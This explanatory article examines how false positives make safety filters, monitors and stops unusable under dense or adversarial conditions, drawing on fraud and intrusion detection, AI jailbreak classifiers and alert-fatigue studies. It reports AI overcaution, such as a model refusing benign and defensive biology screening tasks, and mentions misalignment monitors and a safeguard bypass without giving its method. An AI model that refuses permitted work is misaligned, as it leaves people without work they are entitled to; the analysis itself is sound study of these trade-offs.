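# Safety mechanisms that make a system useless in crowded or adversarial conditions

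## How safety mechanisms decide, and what makes conditions dense

A safety mechanism is a part of a system that exists to prevent harm, such as a bank's fraud check on card payments, a kitchen smoke alarm, or an AI company's screening of the questions people ask a chatbot. It can miss a real danger or act when there is none. Missed dangers get most of the attention, and needless action is usually only a nuisance on an ordinary day. But when a large share of what a system handles looks dangerous, because of a crowd, an attack or the nature of the work, needless blocks and alarms can pile up until nobody can use the system for its purpose. Doctors, safety engineers and computer-security staff dealt with this problem before AI developers did.

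A *filter* blocks an input, an output or an action before it takes effect. A bank's computer that refuses a card payment is a filter. So are the classifiers (small AI models that sort text into categories) around Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a risky biology request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

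A *monitor*, such as a smoke alarm, watches behaviour and raises an alert for someone or something to review. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, monitors its own models while it trains and tests them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October, four automated layers came before the human responders.

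A *stop* halts the whole system or task when a trigger condition occurs. For example, a garage door halts when something crosses its light beam. OpenAI added a stop to its monitor. After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

### Scores and thresholds

Filters, monitors and stops all turn each case into a suspicion score and act when the score passes a *threshold*. The score may be a probability from a neural network or something as crude as the closeness of the nearest obstacle. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The team chose the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations.

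A case is harmful or harmless, and the mechanism acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes: a correct block, a correct pass, a miss (a harmful case gets through) and a false positive (the mechanism acts on a harmless case). The table shows the outcomes for eight invented card payments at three thresholds.

| Payment | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
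| Groceries at the usual shop | Genuine | 0.02 | Correct pass | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Petrol near home | Genuine | 0.05 | Correct pass | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Concert tickets at 2 a.m. | Genuine | 0.20 | Correct pass | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Tiny purchase from an unknown site | Fraud | 0.35 | Miss | Miss | Correct block |
| Hotel deposit abroad | Genuine | 0.45 | Correct pass | Correct pass | False positive |
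| Ring sent to a new address | Genuine | 0.60 | Correct pass | False positive | False positive |
| Three gift cards in a row | Fraud | 0.70 | Miss | Correct block | Correct block |
| Laptop shipped overseas | Fraud | 0.90 | Correct block | Correct block | Correct block |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches two more frauds but blocks two honest customers' purchases. The *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that get through, falls from two in three to zero. The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that the filter blocks, rises from zero to two in five. No threshold gets all eight payments right, because one fraud scores lower than the hotel deposit and the ring. If every fraud scored above every genuine payment, a threshold between the two groups would make no mistakes.

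*CT0* (2026) reports results for a cybersecurity model whose first stage screens a request in about 8 milliseconds. The test set held 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that looked like attacks. At a threshold of 0.3, the first stage caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold therefore caught about 132 more harmful requests and flagged 20 more harmless ones. But the test set has almost ten harmful requests for every harmless one, and where real threats are rare, the same two rates can produce mostly false alarms.

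Developers can also improve the score itself, which can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newer filter flagged 0.05% of ordinary production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version, and resisted attack better. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic attributes the drop to better separation of benign and risky questions, but it gave no miss rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better score and how much from a looser threshold.

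Researchers often grade a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The first stage of *CT0* reached 0.966, where 1 is perfect, but still flagged about one in six of the harmless lookalikes at its more sensitive setting. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a good AUROC for a jailbreak detector does not show how much protection remains at the low false positive rates a public service needs. It recommends testing each family of attacks separately, with a strict limit on false positives and realistic harmless traffic.

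### What each mistake costs

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the standard rule. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful case through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, each measured against the correct decision for that case. Letting the case through costs *pH* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

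*p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*).

The threshold depends only on how bad letting harm through (*H*) is relative to a wrongful block (*B*). If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If *H* is 99 times as bad as *B*, the threshold is 1%. Among 100 cases with exactly a 1% risk, the filter blocks on average 99 harmless cases to catch one harmful one, and it breaks even because the harmful case would have been as bad as the 99 wrongful blocks together. If the people who choose the threshold count *B* as zero, the threshold falls to zero and the filter blocks everything that carries any risk.

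Elkan's card example shows that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large payment that is very probably genuine. Suppose that refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 by preventing further fraud, approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%.

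The same arithmetic applies in medicine. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 2 or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate cancer, because the biopsy is invasive, painful and carries a risk of sepsis, but it might be reasonable for skin cancer, where a biopsy is far less risky.

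Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative, it wrote, was to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it lowers *B*, since the user still gets some answer, and a lower *B* justifies a stricter threshold. But Anthropic has put no numbers on *H* or *B*, so the rule supports erring toward blocking but cannot confirm the size of the margin.

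The rule works only if *p* is a true probability. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might skip the biopsy. A predicted risk can also be too high. *Parallax* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, on 50 legitimate actions such as writing files and sending e-mail. The guard blocked none of them in its default configuration and 18 at maximum security. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that labelled ordinary actions as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier's developers had trained it on the wording of malicious prompts, so its scores for file operations had little to do with the probability of harm.

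Even with perfect probabilities, a strict threshold can be rational and still make a system unusable. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 1% on two services, each of which receives 10,000 requests a day. It might block perhaps 50 requests on a general assistant and 6,000 on a tool for toxicologists. The filter and the assumed harms of its errors are identical, yet users of the first service hardly notice it and users of the second lose most of their work. Both results are optimal under the rule because it assumes that the six-thousandth block of the day does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful. A toxicologist who loses one request in two hundred can rephrase it, but one who loses six in ten gives up on the tool. Whether a developer should then loosen the filter or accept losing toxicologists as users depends on how large *H* really is. For now Anthropic has largely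 chosen to accept the loss. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the newer Fable 5.2, advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

### Where density comes from

The toxicologists work in *dense conditions*, where borderline or harmful inputs, or physical hazards, make up a large share of what the system encounters. A *borderline input* is harmless but closely resembles a harmful one. Density has three sources, which require different remedies.

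A crowd presents many possible hazards at once, so a mechanism that checks each one separately has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a delivery robot halts whenever anyone nearby scores above its threshold, and each harmless pedestrian has a 5% chance of doing so in a given minute. If those chances are independent, the robot halts needlessly in 64% of minutes with twenty pedestrians nearby and in 92% with fifty. Each person in the crowd is no more dangerous than a lone pedestrian, so the remedy has to be judging each person more accurately or planning around them together. The same problem arises with text. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. An assistant that reads two hundred web pages to answer one question gives its filter two hundred chances to block something.

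On some subjects, legitimate work looks like misuse. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. In computer security, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts penetration testing (breaking into a system at its owner's request) in the "high-risk dual use" group. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who does it and under what authorization. The wording of a request rarely establishes either, so reading the text better can help only so far. Even when the text does contain the answer, filters are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in borderline cases. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the share of harmful prompts that a filter blocked minus the share of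 harmless ones. One filter fell from 87 points on ordinary harmless traffic to 22 on harmless prompts chosen to be hard, while another fell only from 80 to 71. A test on ordinary traffic alone would have hidden this difference.

Adversaries add real attacks and disguise them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which lowers the scores of harmful cases into the same range as harmless ones. Adversaries can also deliberately trigger the mechanism by sending harmless inputs that look like attacks. Unlike crowds and vaccine researchers, attackers study the threshold and adjust to it, so a setting that worked last month may not work now.

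### The forms of uselessness

The simplest way a safety mechanism makes a system useless is by blocking legitimate work. A block rate that sounds tolerable for one action compounds over a task. The strictest setting in *Parallax* blocked 36% of legitimate actions. If the blocks were independent, a task needing ten such actions would finish without a block about once in ninety attempts.

A monitor can overwhelm its reviewers even if it blocks nothing by itself. If one team needs the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for each top-priority alert, it can clear sixteen in an eight-hour shift. For any further alerts, the team must decide without investigating whether to pause the work or let it continue. In *Lecture 73*, part of a computer-security course at the University of Texas at Austin, Young warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore an intrusion detection system.

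A safety mechanism can also leave no permitted action, even when each of its prohibitions is sound by itself. A robot in a crowd, for example, may freeze because there is a person near every path. In a milder case, a Claude user who returns to a Fable model after a block may run into the same block again, because the original request is still in the conversation and the classifiers recheck it.

Finally, stopping a system can do harm. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until July 1. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to trusted partners three days earlier for defending computer systems. OpenAI said its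 own pauses that summer brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave priority to restarting safety and alignment work, so the pauses had evidently interrupted some of that work too.

These failures are different from missing real harm. An alarm that rings all day misses nothing, but it is useless. Young points out that it is easy to build a detector that catches every attack, or one that never accuses an innocent user, but hard to build one that does both. A mechanism can also fail both ways at once, blocking honest users while missing a new kind of attack. The distinction matters because the quickest way to reduce misses, a stricter filter, tends to produce more false positives. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine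 coding and debugging. In the company's own tests, weaker models could already find the same software flaws, so the new classifier seems to have added little protection relative to the trouble it caused those users.

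## Why most alarms are false when real threats are rare

The probability that an alarm is true depends on both the detector's error rates and the *base rate*, which is how common a given kind of case is before any screening. At a threshold of 0.3, the first-stage screen of *CT0*, the cybersecurity model, raised roughly 1,778 true alarms and only 14 false ones, because about nine-tenths of its test set was harmful. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same screen at the same threshold would produce about 75 false alarms for each true one.

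### From error rates to precision

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are true. Call the base rate of harm *p*, the false positive rate *F*, and the detection rate *T* (the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate). Among *N* cases, *pN* are harmful, and the detector flags *pTN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − *p*)*FN* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms removes *N*:

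precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to alarms. The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to calculate mentally, because it is just the odds of harm before the alarm, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *T*/*F*. A detector that flags 99% of harmful cases (*T*) and 1% of harmless ones (*F*) multiplies the odds by 99. If the odds start at about 1 to 10,000, they end at about 1 to 100.

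Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones, so a patient with a positive result has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher, and Axelsson also found the result surprising. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of considering the accuracy of the test but neglecting the rarity of the condition. It can mislead anyone who looks for rare events. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), for example, warns engineers who use software to find structural damage in images against the same mistake.

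### Axelsson's intrusion-detection case

Axelsson wrote mainly about software that monitors computers for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, where the computers write a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) each day. The site has about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. That makes 20 hostile records in a million, so *p* is 2 in 100,000. If ten records make one "event", the detector classifies 100,000 events a day, of which two are hostile.

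| False positive rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision with perfect detection | Precision with 70% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 67% | 58% |

Missing nearly a third of intrusions lowers precision far less than a tenfold rise in false alarms does. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. False alarms have to be few relative to intrusions, which at this site requires a false positive rate below about 1 in 100,000 events. In the published tests that Axelsson compared with this standard, detectors that flag anything unusual mostly had rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close, but one of those results came from a test with simulated traffic, which Axelsson suspected varied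 too little to trigger the false alarms of a real network.

The standard rests on several guesses. Nobody had measured the base rate. Axelsson also assumed that the site's one security officer would tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false. No one had tested this in computer security, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the device by that point. The model also has only one kind of intrusion and a fixed unit of ten records. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* treats the choice of unit as one of two key obstacles to measuring these systems, alongside the base-rate fallacy. A false positive rate means little unless the unit is known. If the detector gave one verdict per user per day instead of one per event, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean a false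 alarm about every six weeks. That rate would also be much harder to achieve, since each verdict would cover thousands of events.

Later researchers accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about what follows from it. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) object to setting a required level of false alarms without considering the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, they find that responding to alarms from one of their detectors is worthwhile even if only one session in 15 million is an intrusion, at which point about 499 of every 500 alarms are false. Elkan's rule gives the same break-even point. They also used the base rate from a 1998 test that simulated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions a day. The detector's lowest-cost setting caught 72%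 of intrusions and flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions, producing about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day. The resulting precision of 24% is well below what Axelsson thought an officer would tolerate.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth using, as long as people keep responding to the alarms with the same care. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a team whose detector for malicious commands produced far more false positives than they expected. They traced this to the base rate, but still preferred having analysts review the extra alarms to risking a missed attack. Ulvila and Gaffney found that once more than about 0.7% of sessions are intrusions, the cheapest policy is to treat every session as an intrusion. That policy would keep out intruders, but it would also block every legitimate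 user.

Precision can also mislead on its own. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that a detector can approach perfect precision by raising hardly any alarms, and so catching hardly any attacks. They recommend plotting the detection rate against precision for several base rates, because the true base rate is uncertain and can change. They also note that if operators cannot keep up with false alarms and keep increasing the penalty they assign to each one, the best setting is eventually to raise no alarms. The operators then need more staff or a better detector.

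The fallacy persists among specialists, though it is unclear how widely. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. They judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers and at least partly present in at least 17%. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of those who answered said the fallacy occurs frequently in the field. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision but warn that it too is misleading if the test data contain an unrealistic share of attacks. The *CT0* test set, for example, would give a precision of 99%.

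### Two base rates that are easy to confuse

Whether an alarm is false depends on what counts as a real threat. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 14.4 million alerts that a network monitor raised at a supercomputing centre in Illinois between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and a single break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,101 of those. Another 27% came from failed attacks, nearly all of them network scans. At least 49% were "benign triggers", in which the monitor correctly recognized a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity. The team could not classify the remaining 24%.

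The precision of this set of alerts is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true alerts, at least 27% if failed attempts also count, and at least 76% if every correctly recognized pattern counts. These percentages may not hold elsewhere because the centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, but the large share of benign triggers fits what analysts report. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners, who attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

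Failed attacks and benign triggers both produce alerts, but an increase in failed attacks means something different from an increase in benign triggers. Suppose the detector at Axelsson's site catches every attack and flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless events. There are two attacks on Monday and 200 on Tuesday. On Wednesday there are two again, but a hired security tester generates 660 harmless events that resemble attacks, and the detector flags 30% of them.

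| Day | Attacks | Borderline harmless events | Alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0 | 102 | 2% |
| Tuesday | 200 | 0 | 300 | 67% |
| Wednesday | 2 | 660 | 299 | 0.7% |

Suppose a system raises almost the same number of alarms on Tuesday and Wednesday, but two in three are real on Tuesday and fewer than one in a hundred are real on Wednesday. More attacks raise the base rate of harm and therefore precision, the share of alarms that are real, whereas more borderline inputs lower precision. Both increase the workload, so a tripling of alerts is no evidence that the danger has tripled. An attacker can exploit this confusion because, as Cárdenas and colleagues note, an intruder can influence both the frequency of attacks and the number of false alarms.

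After a serious flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, companies that the supercomputing centre had hired to test its defences set off about 2.5 million alerts related to the flaw. That was about a sixth of all the alerts in the 20 months that Yang and colleagues examined.

### A false positive rate is an average

Wednesday's calculation works for any mixture of ordinary and borderline inputs. Let *q* be the share of harmless inputs that are borderline. If the detector flags a share *f_b* of the borderline ones and *f_0* of the ordinary ones, its overall false positive rate is

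*F* = *q* · *f_b* + (1 − *q*) · *f_0*.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless inputs (*f_0*) and 30% of borderline ones (*f_b*). If 1% of harmless inputs are borderline, the overall false positive rate *F* is 0.4%, and three-quarters of the false positives come from that 1%. If 60% are borderline, *F* is 18%. With a detection rate of 90% and one harmful input in a thousand, the filter's precision falls from 18% in the first case to 0.5% in the second, even though the filter and its threshold are the same. In both cases, the filter blocks 30% of the requests from a harmless user whose requests are all borderline, so the 0.4% average greatly understates how often this user is blocked.

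Real detectors show gaps of this size. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were language models that judged each request by reading it. Others were probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the answering model. The researchers used coding prompts as ordinary traffic. As borderline traffic, they used harmless security questions that experts had chosen because they look like attacks, such as how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The last two columns below apply the mixture formula to their measurements.

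| Detector | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, borderline | *F* if 1% borderline | *F* if 60% borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.95% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.44% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.27% | 4.1% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system | 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.15% | 3.3% |

Each detector flagged borderline prompts at least 30 times as often as ordinary ones. Chemistry questions show a similar pattern. The earlier of the two Anthropic filters averaged 0.38% on production traffic, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written for specialists.

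*BioFirewall* (2026) reports on AI models that had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to handle 37 of the 100 benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet also refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Those refusals were arguably false positives too, because screening for toxins is defensive work. Counting them would put Sonnet's false positive rate on this job at 47%.

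An average rate is still valid. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the newer Anthropic filter is good evidence that most users will never notice it. But a filter that blocked a quarter of all borderline requests and no others would also score 0.05% if one request in 500 were borderline. To tell which kind of filter they have, developers must measure *f_b* separately and estimate *q* for each group of users.

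### Whether better detectors solve the problem

If *F* falls far enough, precision becomes high at any base rate. This partly supports the objection that the problem is bad detectors, and that detectors are improving. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Axelsson's argument as a reason to replace older detectors with ones that can reason about their input.

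Improving a detector can change *T*, *f_0* and *f_b*, and changing the last two changes *F*. It cannot change *p* or *q*, which describe the traffic. Raising *T* helps least, because a detector that already catches 70% of attacks can gain at most 43% more true alarms. Lowering *F* has no such limit, and the newer Anthropic filter flags less than a seventh as much production traffic as its predecessor. At Axelsson's site, a sevenfold cut in *F* from 0.1% would raise precision from 2% to about 12%, so most alarms would still be false.

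For people in dense conditions, the important number is *f_b*, which can also fall. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of resistance to attack. They took this as a sign that the high rate on hard questions came mainly from the classifiers' limited ability, which scale could overcome. Other gains are less clear. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged half as many borderline prompts as Gemini 2.5 Flash but missed 16% of short attack prompts, compared with 9% for Flash, so Pro may simply have been more lenient. The AlphaEvolve probe had far fewer false positives than Flash and missed about as many short attacks, but it missed 32% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash.

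The errors a detector avoids also depend on which ones its developers try to reduce. Kramár and colleagues scored their detectors with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses and 2 on false positives in borderline traffic. They explain that a detector should almost never flag ordinary prompts but may occasionally flag borderline ones. If every wrongful flag does equal harm, a ratio of 50 to 2 suits a service where about 4% of harmless requests are borderline. Where 60% are borderline, false positives on those requests should carry more weight than false positives on ordinary ones. The team set the probes' thresholds on data that contained ordinary prompts and attacks but no borderline prompts.

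Another approach is to raise the share of attacks in the traffic the detector reads. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. If the first stage misses almost no attacks, the base rate at the second stage is nearly ten times as high. But the harmless requests that reach the second stage are disproportionately those that look like attacks. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are borderline and the first stage forwards all of them. Then about 10% of the harmless requests at the second stage are borderline, and the ratio of borderline requests to attacks is almost unchanged. The cascade saves money and filters out easy cases, but the second classifier still has to distinguish the borderline requests from attacks.

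Operators can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats a single alarm as weak evidence when hackers are rare, and calculates how long to wait for further signals before acting. At Axelsson's site, with perfect detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, one alarm means a 2% chance of an intrusion, and a second, independent alarm about the same activity would raise it to 95%. But waiting gives a real intruder more time, and second alarms are seldom independent of first ones, since a legitimate scan that looks like an attack once will look like one again.

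## What repeated false alarms do to the people who review them

People usually investigate alarms less carefully after many have needed no action, a decline in attention called *alert fatigue*. When the alarms are requests for permission, such as an AI agent's request to run a command, it is usually called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

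Both terms cover three distinct causes. In *overload*, alarms arrive faster than anyone can investigate them. In *habituation*, people pay less attention to a signal because it keeps repeating. In *rational discounting*, people notice the alarms but respond in proportion to how often past alarms were true.

| Cause | What makes responses worse | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Too many alarms for the time available, even if all are true | More staff or fewer alarms |
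| Habituation | Repetition of similar alarms, even at an easy pace | A rest, or an alarm that looks or sounds different |
| Rational discounting | A low share of true alarms, even if alarms are few | Experience of alarms that are more often true |

A looser threshold usually causes overload, habituation and discounting together, because the extra false alarms take up time, repeat the same signal and lower precision. That makes the causes hard to separate in the records of a hospital or a security team. An experiment can separate them more easily by changing one thing at a time. Suppose two groups each receive 100 alarms over two hours, and 10 are true in one group and 60 in the other. A difference in how the two groups respond would suggest discounting. If both groups responded less well as the session went on, that would suggest habituation. If they responded better when given four hours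 instead of two, that would suggest overload.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a series of experiments on false alarms in 1984. He warned participants that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them watch the time approach on a clock, and then cancelled the shock. He measured fear by heart rate and skin conductance. After one false alarm, people reacted less fearfully to the next threat. The drop was larger when the cancelled threat had seemed more probable and when the new threat closely resembled it. Telling people why he had cancelled the first threat did not restore its credibility.

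Overload cannot explain these results, since each person had only one threat at a time to think about. The effect of resemblance fits habituation, but the effect of probability fits discounting better, because a failed forecast is stronger evidence against the forecaster if it was confident than if it was tentative. Other experiments in the series looked at action, which is not the same as fear. Participants could protect themselves at any point during three minutes of staged warnings, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. If people generally decide that early, their existing opinion of an alarm may matter more than anything its later stages add.

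In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Colours and aircraft cockpit sounds marked three levels of urgency. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered either all or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, also covers 138 students and reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. This is the clearest evidence for discounting, because the experimenters controlled the share of true alarms.

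Calling this matching behaviour "rational" is too generous. Under Elkan's rule, two alarms that look the same and are equally likely to be true should get the same response. If 25 of 100 such alarms are true, a student who answers a random 25 catches about six true alarms and wastes about 19 responses, while a student who answers all 100 catches 25 and wastes 75. The best policy is to answer every alarm if catching a true one is worth more than three wasted responses, and to answer none if it is worth less, so matching is never the best policy. The 10% of students who did not match were closer to the rule than the rest.

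Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that are almost always false. If people also match their response rate to the share of those alarms that are real, a more sensitive detector can lead them to investigate fewer attacks. At the small site Axelsson imagined, a detector that catches every attack and flags 0.1% of harmless events has a precision of 2%. A security officer who matched that rate would investigate 2% of the alarms, and so 2% of the attacks. A detector that catches only 70% of attacks but flags 0.01% of harmless events has a precision of about 12%, and the same officer would investigate about 9% of the attacks.

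*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. On 40 of 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. Each of the other groups had a spoken alarm that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the experimenters told them which way it would err. The last column of the table gives d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells real failures from normal readings, regardless of how willing they are to say "failure".

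| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The two faulty alarms made the same number of mistakes, but the one prone to false alarms left students slower and less accurate than students who had no alarm. They still paid attention to it, agreeing with 93% of its true alarms and only 35% of its false ones, and the delay suggests that they re-read the gauge each time before deciding. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could fully trust its silence, yet they also did worse at the joystick task while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the constant interruptions broke the students' concentration, that obvious errors made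 them distrust the alarm altogether, or that they kept glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alert. In each case, doubt about the alarm took time and attention that the other task needed, so discounting an alarm can cause overload. The groups had only about eight students each, and failures were common, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who wait weeks for a real event.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States about tornado warnings. Neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Yet between 1986 and 2004, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings, other things being equal. One possible reason for the survey result is that residents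 did not know how often warnings were false. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual share, and they thought the warnings more accurate than they were. The students in the alarm experiments had heard in advance, or learned within the hour, how far to trust an alarm. People who review alarms at work learn this faster than homeowners who hear a few warnings a year, so the laboratory results probably apply better to control rooms than to towns.

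### Searching for rare targets

A reviewer for whom 1% of alarms are real is in much the same position as an airport screener who finds a weapon in 1% of bags. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues built an artificial baggage-screening task and cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that drivers are worse at noticing road hazards when hazards are rare.

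Even a careful screener would make some of these extra misses. When weapons go from being in one bag in two to one in a hundred, the odds formula for alarms divides the odds of a weapon by 99 before the screener looks at the bag. The same suspicious shape should then leave the screener less convinced. A screener who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, and counted a miss and a needless search as equal, would require stronger evidence before searching a bag and so miss more weapons. At an airport a miss is far worse than a needless search, so screeners should resist requiring more evidence.

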